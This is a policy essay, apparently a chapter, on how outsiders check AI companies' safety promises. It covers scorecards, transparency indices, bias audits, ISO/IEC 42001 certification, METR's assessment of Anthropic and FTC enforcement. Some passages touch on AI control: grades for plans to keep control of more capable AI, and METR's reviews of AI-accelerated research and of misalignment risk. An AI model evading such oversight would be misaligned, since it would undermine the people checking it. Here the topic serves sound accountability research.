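Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. It should also suit the company's role, since a firm without models has no model weights to protect. Companies should have to show the public what they did, for example in a report six months later.

The third recommendation would help most, because nearly all the uncertainty in the scores comes from missing information. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. But someone would still have to check such reports. For example, Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to find weaknesses through its bug bounty programme, which pays them for reporting what they find, but it did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

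### Scoring the Seoul commitments

One promise from the 2024 Seoul summit is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a frontier safety framework. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish one, and four more joined later, according to METR. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not done so by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

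This count shows only whether a document exists. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, assesses the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on each criterion. They marked down phrases such as "we may consider", because a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing.

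The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have developed their practices over decades. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to meet that standard, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises.

If one company copied the best existing answer to each criterion from its rivals, it would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best answers would score 75% and the median was 20%. Many of the missing commitments are therefore ones that at least one competitor has already made.

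SaferAI's researchers scored only what companies commit to in their frameworks. They acknowledge that this could underrate a company with good practices but a short framework, or overrate one that writes a good framework but does little. For example, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of the framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out, so someone reading only that version would not know xAI had proposed them.

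### Why the transparency average fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many uses) on how much they disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. It concludes that earlier progress on transparency has deteriorated, but the researchers changed the index a lot between editions.

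| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because of the new method. Companies wrote their own reports and could add information that had not been public, which they did for about 17 indicators on average. This helped readers, but it does not mean that the companies had changed how they built their models. Several, for example, earned points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

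The published scores allow a rough breakdown of the 2025 decline by company. Nine of the 2024 companies appear again in 2025, five do not, and four companies are new.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine returning companies in 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | about 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025, including the four new ones | 41 |

Of the 17-point fall, about three points come from the departure of companies with above-average scores, and about eight from the arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 21. The other six points, roughly a third of the fall, come from lower scores among the returning companies.

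Part of even that six-point drop came from a change in who wrote the reports, not from companies becoming more secretive. Anthropic and Mistral, two of the nine, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers wrote them from what they could find. In 2025, the researchers' reports scored about half as high on average as companies' own reports. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by only about two points, because large gains by IBM (from 64 to 95) and Writer (from 56 to 72) nearly made up for losses by the other five.

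The new indicators also complicate comparisons between the 2024 and 2025 scores, because some are stricter and others more lenient. A company could once earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even in general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for late in training. The more lenient indicators give a point to a company that says it lacks some information and names the supplier that has it. To separate this effect from changes in the companies' behaviour, the researchers could rescore the 2024 reports with the 2025 indicators.

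Comparing what the same company disclosed in each year gives better evidence of a decline than comparing averages. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs withheld the size of its training data in 2025, after disclosing it the year before. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. The researchers received 14 reports in 2024 and only seven in 2025, although they contacted more companies the second time. Some important developers did become less open, but the 17-point fall in the average score greatly exaggerates the change at the companies scored in both years.

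Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and have no score for 2025. xAI did not submit a report either, but the researchers scored it anyway and gave it 14, the joint lowest mark. A company that expects a poor score can sometimes avoid it by declining, so a scorecard is more informative when it covers every important company, whether or not they cooperate.

### Letter grades from experts

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available by 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts used it to give each company a letter grade in each area, deciding for themselves how heavily to weigh each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

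Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns their plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. None scored above a D+ there, and six of the nine failed.

Letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ requires at least 2.3 points, and OpenAI scored 2.28, so its grade fell from the C+ it had in the previous edition. If the overall score is a plain average across experts and areas, a single expert could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by grading it one step higher in about three of the six areas.

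The main advantage of expert grades is that experts can weigh facts that a yes-or-no question would miss. Anthropic would pass a yes-or-no indicator of whether a company limits military uses of its models, because it has restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The experts nevertheless criticised its "questionable military engagements", which included a reported link to an air strike that hit a school. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system but that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. An expert can consider whether limits are adequate if the company cannot tell how a customer uses its model.

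But outsiders cannot retrace the experts' judgement. Wang and colleagues published a reason and, where they found one, a source for each of their 480 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential. A C could mean that all seven experts thought a company mediocre, or that some thought it good and others dangerous. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each area would distinguish these cases without identifying any expert.

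The publisher also has a stake in the subject. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, in which the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. A company could take great care over safety and still reject the statement, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the publisher. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

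This is a reason to read the grades alongside the evidence, but not to dismiss them. Two indicators out of 37 cannot explain an F, and the institute did not choose the grades. Other scorers also have interests. SaferAI, for instance, discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's study.

### How much the scorecards agree

Some companies appear on several scorecards, which shows how much depends on what the researchers chose to measure.

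| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (SaferAI) | Transparency, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Overall safety (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35 | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 31 | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Declined | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | No framework | 95 | Not graded |

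Anthropic and OpenAI do fairly well by most of these measures, and Meta usually comes behind them. IBM has the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, at 95 points, but it signed the Seoul commitments and has not published a framework. It did promise one, though it might reply that its models are too small to pose severe risks. The missing framework is better evidence of whether IBM keeps its word than its score is, because the index mostly measures disclosures that IBM had never promised.

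The studies are also not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Wang and colleagues based their method on an earlier edition of that index.

These scorecards cover well-known developers, a tiny share of the companies that use AI. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation studied far more, 2,972 companies. Scoring that many with 100 indicators and two scorers for each, as in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, would require almost 600,000 separate judgements. Very broad studies generally have to ask simpler questions or check each answer less closely, so they are better suited to describing business as a whole than to judging one firm.

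### Silence counted as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero if they found no evidence that it had met an indicator. A zero could therefore mean that the company had broken its promise or that it had kept it without telling anyone. Most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights.

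Scoring silence as failure is defensible because it encourages companies to publish, and because a promise nobody can check is worth little to outsiders. Secrecy is also not always necessary, since at least one company had published enough to meet each of the indicators on protecting model weights. But the score then measures only the compliance that companies have demonstrated, and readers can easily mistake it for a measure of actual compliance.

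Reporting a range would avoid the mistake. Suppose a company demonstrably meets 12 of 30 indicators and fails three, and has published nothing relevant to the other 15. The usual rule gives it a score of 40%, but its true score could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A reader who saw that range would know that the main problem was missing evidence.

In Stanford HAI's 2026 report, a table of leading models' results on responsible AI benchmarks is mostly blank for fairness, security and factuality. Leaving an entry blank is more accurate than recording a zero, because the developer may have run a different test, run none, or kept a bad result to itself. Still, the pattern is some evidence of developers' priorities. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 developers had published tests of what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at the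 same time. Good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the developer in court.

No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. So even where the table has an entry, readers may not be able to tell whether the model did well because it was capable or because it had already seen the questions.

### Publishing counted as doing

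The opposite error is to give a company credit for an action when it has only described one. All 16 companies earned a White House point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, though a company could belong without contributing anything. Wang and colleagues were more careful about the next indicator, on whether the forum shares information about risks. They gave no points for consortium membership because they could not tell whether the consortium shared such information.

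The Future of Life Institute's index helped the experts who graded Meta limit this error by using separate indicators for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and for its record. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the institute judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. A scorer who had read only the policy would have missed this. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents. This treats companies equally, but it tends to favour those with something to hide, because it leaves out what outsiders can sometimes learn from lawsuits and journalists.

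### Companies learn the questions

Companies can raise their scores once they know the indicators. Wan and colleagues sent every company its provisional score and invited corrections. On average, the companies updated their answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The researchers had also given companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the examples' format.

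Researchers score companies partly to get them to disclose more. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find nothing that 11 of 16 companies had published about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 developers disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues credit some of the new disclosures to the index. The two groups of companies are different, so this is not a simple before-and-after comparison, but companies evidently answer some questions when asked publicly.

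Scoring may lead companies to improve their answers without improving anything else. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that could raise each company's future grade "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but a policy would help employees only if they trusted it. Companies may also aim only to avoid embarrassment. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 transparency index all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to seek very high ones.

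New questions each year would be harder for companies to prepare for, but they would also make years harder to compare, as happened in 2025. A good compromise would be a fixed set of indicators to measure trends and a second set that changes without notice. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, which makes its trends easier to interpret but gives companies more time to prepare.

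A high score can also reflect a company's cooperation rather than its safety. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have supplied evidence that the experts could not find for the other four.

### What companies would have done anyway

A score of 53% on the White House commitments does not show that the commitments changed anything. Every company earned the point for reporting its model's capabilities, for example, which companies do to attract customers.

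The scores also give companies credit for actions that predate their promises. Wang and colleagues asked their AI search tool for actions "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI earned a point for its bug bounty programme, which fulfilled a promise it made in July 2023 but had launched that April, so the promise cannot have been the reason it started.

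To estimate the effect of a promise, researchers would need scores from before companies made it and scores for similar companies that never did. Suppose the signatories' average on the same indicators rose from 35% to 53%, while the average for similar companies that did not sign rose from 30% to 44%. The signatories would have gained 18 points and the others 14, so only about four points of the signatories' gain would seem to be due to the promise.

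Even this estimate could overstate the promise's effect if companies that already planned to improve were more likely to sign, or understate it if companies that did not sign copied those that did. It would also be hard to find enough comparable companies that did not sign, since most of the leading American developers did.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies' progress reports should make clear whether a commitment changed their conduct. Companies have an obvious reason to say it did, so a dated list of what each company was already doing when it signed would be more useful. Outsiders could then work out for themselves what was new.

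## What audits and certificates establish

Scorecards depend on what companies choose to publish. An auditor can learn more by running the product or reading the company's internal records, and at least one outside audit led large companies to fix serious faults. But an audit covers only the questions set for it, and the company often chooses those questions, picks the auditor and decides how much of the findings to publish.

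### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs criteria that the company could fail to meet. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but an auditor checking whether an AI system is "safe" may have nothing comparable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies too early, because the companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. Cotra works at METR, which does this kind of assessment.

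The auditor also needs access to the company's training data, earlier versions of the model and records of decisions, which the company often treats as trade secrets. Anyone can test a product that is on sale, but testing shows only what the system does, not why, and it usually happens after the system has affected people.

The other two requirements, independence and somebody who must act on the result, match the last two of the four conditions for accountability. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In response to the result, a regulator could impose a fine, a board could stop a launch, or a customer could cancel a contract.

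It is hard for an audit to combine good access with independence. A company's own staff can carry out an internal audit with excellent access but little independence. A second-party auditor, an outsider whom the company pays, may see a good deal but would like to be hired again. A third-party auditor, from an independent body, can criticise much more freely but often sees only the finished product.

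### Auditing a product before launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit that takes place while a company is still developing a product. The company's own AI principles serve as the criteria. To show how it would work, they imagined a consultancy with two clients. One wants software to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. The audit has five stages:

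1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, which principles apply, and whom it could affect. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and hardly touch the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is responsible for each part of the product and interview them. They also start listing the ways it could fail, using a method from safety engineering. A false alarm from the child abuse software might separate a family, while a missed case might leave a child in danger.
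3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the product's documents, including descriptions of the model and its training data. For the smile detector, these show that about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
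5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree a plan with the product team for reducing the remaining risks, and write a summary report.

The smile detector is the more interesting example because it seems harmless. The mapping stage shows that it could exclude people with autism and people from cultures where a serious expression is expected in formal photographs. An engineer who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this.

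Both clients are fictional, so the examples explain the method but do not show how many faults it would catch in practice. Raji and colleagues also leave open how a company should choose which products to audit. This matters because the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often ended up helping the teams that were already willing.

An internal audit can inform a decision to abandon a product, but the auditors report mainly to people inside the company and need managers to act on what they find. They are also employees who can lose their jobs, as two of the paper's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, did at Google. Outsiders benefit mainly from the documents the audit creates, which an external auditor could later examine if the company allowed it.

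### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known outside audit needed no cooperation from the companies. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin tone. They ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. All three products were almost perfect on men with lighter skin but got at least a fifth of the women with darker skin wrong.

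Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing them. In August 2018, about six months after publication, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
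|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three audited companies had released new versions and greatly reduced their errors. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were about as bad in 2018 as the audited companies had been the year before. This is good evidence that the audit made a difference, because an industry-wide improvement should have benefited Amazon and Kairos too.

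This evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have started out much worse and improved just as quickly as the audited companies. The audited companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect, so they could have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of images it had assembled, far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. So a company's own figure can differ a lot from an auditor's, even when both try to measure the same thing.

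*Gender Shades* needed very little access to the products because its test was simple. It checked whether each product labeled photographs correctly, and anyone with the photographs could repeat it. No law required the companies to respond, but the results were embarrassing and the fault was fixable. The audit's scope was narrow, though. Guessing a politician's gender from a portrait is a different task from matching a blurred face to a police database, so a better result on the first does not show that a product is fit for the second. Amazon drew much the same distinction when it disputed the follow-up audit.

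### New York City's compulsory bias audits

Two researchers undertook *Gender Shades* on their own initiative. New York City has tried to make audits routine for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

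The main calculation is the impact ratio, the law's term for a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

The employer's posted summary must include these ratios, the rates behind them, the number of people in each group, the data source and the audit date. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise after that, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

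The median rule can hide differences among the top scorers, where they matter most. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 candidates from each of two groups, and 500 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 90 of them come from the first group, the second group's chance of an interview is one ninth of the first group's. The published audit would not show this difference.

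The law also does not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software and how to interpret the evidence.

Most importantly, Local Law 144 imposes no obligations when an audit finds a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes. An employer could post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

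### Why a missing audit proved nothing

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports that employers published only nineteen audits linked to the law in the law's first six months. In the largest check, *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

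The study cannot show that the other 373 employers, 95% of the total, were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have used it in a way the law does not cover. The city's rules apply only if a tool's output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor in the decision. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it is exempt, and does not have to tell anyone.

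The rate of compliance with the duty to post an audit could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all 373 used a covered tool, to 100%, if none did. If 182 of them did, the rate was 9% (18 out of 200). Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because finding nothing on an employer's website does not indicate a breach.

The same discretion makes the 18 published audits a poor sample of the tools that New York employers use, so their results are hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above the four-fifths threshold. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer that got a bad result could also stop using the tool, or conclude that the law had never applied to it, and the public would never see the audit.

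The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that enforcement of Local Law 144 by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) cites poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one.

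The word "potential" matters here too, because a complete investigation would have to establish which tools each company used and how much weight its recruiters gave them. The Comptroller's team clearly looked harder than the agency, which had relied largely on complaints. That is a weak method when applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

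A small change to the law would help more than better inspections alone. The city could require every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a sentence explaining how it reached that conclusion. Posting neither would then itself be a violation, and investigators could disprove a false statement.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate verifies

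ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, was published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so a certificate covers an organisation's procedures and not the behaviour of its products. Unlike Local Law 144, it does not require a number that describes how a tool treats people. Stanford HAI found that 36% of organisations surveyed cite the standard as an influence on their responsible AI practices, though being influenced by a standard is much easier than getting certified.

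The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and record-keeping. The other clauses matter more for what an outsider can learn from a certificate.

| Clause | What the auditor looks for | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | A defined scope for the management system | Which products and departments are inside it |
| 5. Leadership | An AI policy and clear responsibilities | What the policy promises |
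| 6. Planning | A method for assessing risks and effects on people, a plan for dealing with them, and management's acceptance of the risks that remain | How much risk is acceptable |
| 8. Operation | Evidence that staff carried out the assessments and the plan | How deeply to examine each product |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audits and reviews by management | What to measure, and how |
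| 10. Improvement | Records of failures and of what the company did about them | Which correction is adequate |

Clause 6 is the clearest example of how a certified company can ship a biased model. The vendor of the hiring tool discussed under fairness metrics, which had a selection-rate ratio of 0.4, could measure the ratio, record it as a risk, note that the groups differ in their qualifications, and have the responsible manager accept the remaining risk. The vendor would then have followed the procedure without changing the ratio. A chatbot developer could do the same with a high rate of false answers, because the standard sets no maximum error rate.

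The standard also has an annex of 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and information for users. The company chooses which controls apply to it and explains its choices in a Statement of Applicability. Companies usually publish the certificate but not this statement or the auditor's report, so an outsider learns that the company passed but little about what it had to do.

Certification bodies are formally third parties, but the company they certify pays them. National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, which gives them some protection from pressure and a reason to be careful. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. Auditors examine a sample of records, so even a sound audit can miss a team that ignored the procedures.

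The certificate still has some value. A company with no procedure for measuring bias may never discover that its product is biased, and a certified company should at least have records that a court or regulator could demand later. A buyer who wants to know about the product itself should ask for the certificate's scope, the Statement of Applicability and the test results. The certificate is a poor substitute for the test results if the vendor refuses to share them.

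### An audit that the vendor paid for

Pymetrics, an American company, sold games that employers used to screen job candidates. Its software compared candidates' gameplay with that of the employer's successful staff. The company paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software and let them examine its source code and data, which outsiders rarely see. Christo Wilson and colleagues published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021).

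The researchers mainly investigated whether pymetrics did what it claimed. The company promised to test each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. The researchers checked whether the code ran this test correctly, whether the model used demographic data directly, and whether there were safeguards against an employee making a mistake or deliberately bypassing the test. They concluded that the software passed, with some reservations.

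The audit did not establish whether the games identify people who will do the job well, which may be the most important question for a rejected candidate. Equal selection rates across groups don't show that the games do this, since a lottery would also produce equal rates.

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, so the paper includes the company's response as well as the audit. The company explains that it had to reconcile its approach to fairness with ethical concerns, the law and what its clients wanted. The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines, so it was a reasonable choice for a company selling to American employers. The rule's origin answers the complaint that pymetrics picked an arbitrary test, but not the complaint that the audit was too narrow.

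An accurate audit can mislead people if the company advertises it too broadly. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The consultancy ORCAA had audited only one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. A customer hiring experienced managers could easily have thought the audit covered that use too.

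Good experimental evidence from another industry shows that how companies hire auditors affects what the auditors report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

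AI audits involve more judgement than smokestack readings, which have a right answer, so the reform's effect might be smaller or larger for AI. But New York could easily copy the reform by collecting a fee from employers that use hiring tools and assigning the auditors itself. Local Law 144 currently lets an auditor count as independent while taking a fee from the employer or vendor.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

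METR takes no payment for its assessments, and in 2026 it got deeper access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get. It used this access partly to review the company's August report on the risks of its models. One section covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A company whose AI helps build better AI could develop models faster than anyone can check their safety.

Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators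 implied a factor of 1.97.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet" two. The public report's wording was accurate for 1.97, but a reader could just as well have imagined 1.3. METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

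In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

A scorecard based on public documents could not have found this problem, because the public sentence was defensible on its own. The problem appeared only when somebody compared that sentence with the company's private estimate. This is the best argument for giving auditors access to internal records.

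### What METR saw and could not publish

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, unreleased models and the use of AI in research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

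Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

The redactions matter because the published evidence leaves open how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, which is nearly three years of progress in one at the earlier pace. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that its readers cannot see.

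Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their AI research. The concern about speed is serious, because publishing such details could undermine the safety purpose of the exercise. But a company could give the same reasons for hiding something embarrassing, and a reader could not tell the two cases apart.

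METR's terms reduced this problem by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

Deeper access seems to have made publication harder. Three METR researchers had reviewed a different section of the August report under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing. But they had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR had in the later assessment, so the absence of redactions may simply mean that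 they saw little worth redacting.

Anthropic also controlled access. It could decline individual requests, and partway through the audit it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so dropping the check is not evidence that the division was a bad one. But outsiders want to verify promises to invest in safety, and METR could not finish checking this one even though it already had access to the company.

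METR disclosed other pressures on its independence. Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which an auditor may need even if it takes no fee.

Anthropic has announced that METR and other evaluators will continue this kind of work, following a commitment it made in September 2026. The main weakness is still that readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report, but suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. As a less forceful option, a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could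 read the unredacted report and publish whether it supports the conclusions. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence on a fixed date, since details that would help a competitor this year may be of little use in two years.

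## When a voluntary promise can be enforced

An auditor can show that a company's statement was misleading, but only courts and regulators can penalise the company for it. They have mostly acted on specific statements, such as a claimed accuracy of 98%, and have usually left general ones like "we are committed to fairness" unpunished. Newer laws in California and the European Union also give the largest developers duties concerning their safety frameworks.

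### Claims to consumers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so publishing an untested figure can break the law even if the figure later turns out to be right.

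A promise such as "We are committed to fairness" usually cannot be enforced, because reasonable buyers do not take it as a fact about the product. Lawyers call such statements puffery. The promise is also compatible with almost any result, whereas an investigator can test a factual claim such as "98% accurate".

Workado, an American company, made an accuracy claim for its tool that detects AI-written text. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the tool worked well only on academic writing, and that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text, where a coin toss would average 50%. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from claiming an accuracy it can't support with reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers and file compliance reports. Workado paid no fine, but each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate.

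Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement in September 2024, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. It agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would either define the measure and explain the calculation or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure.

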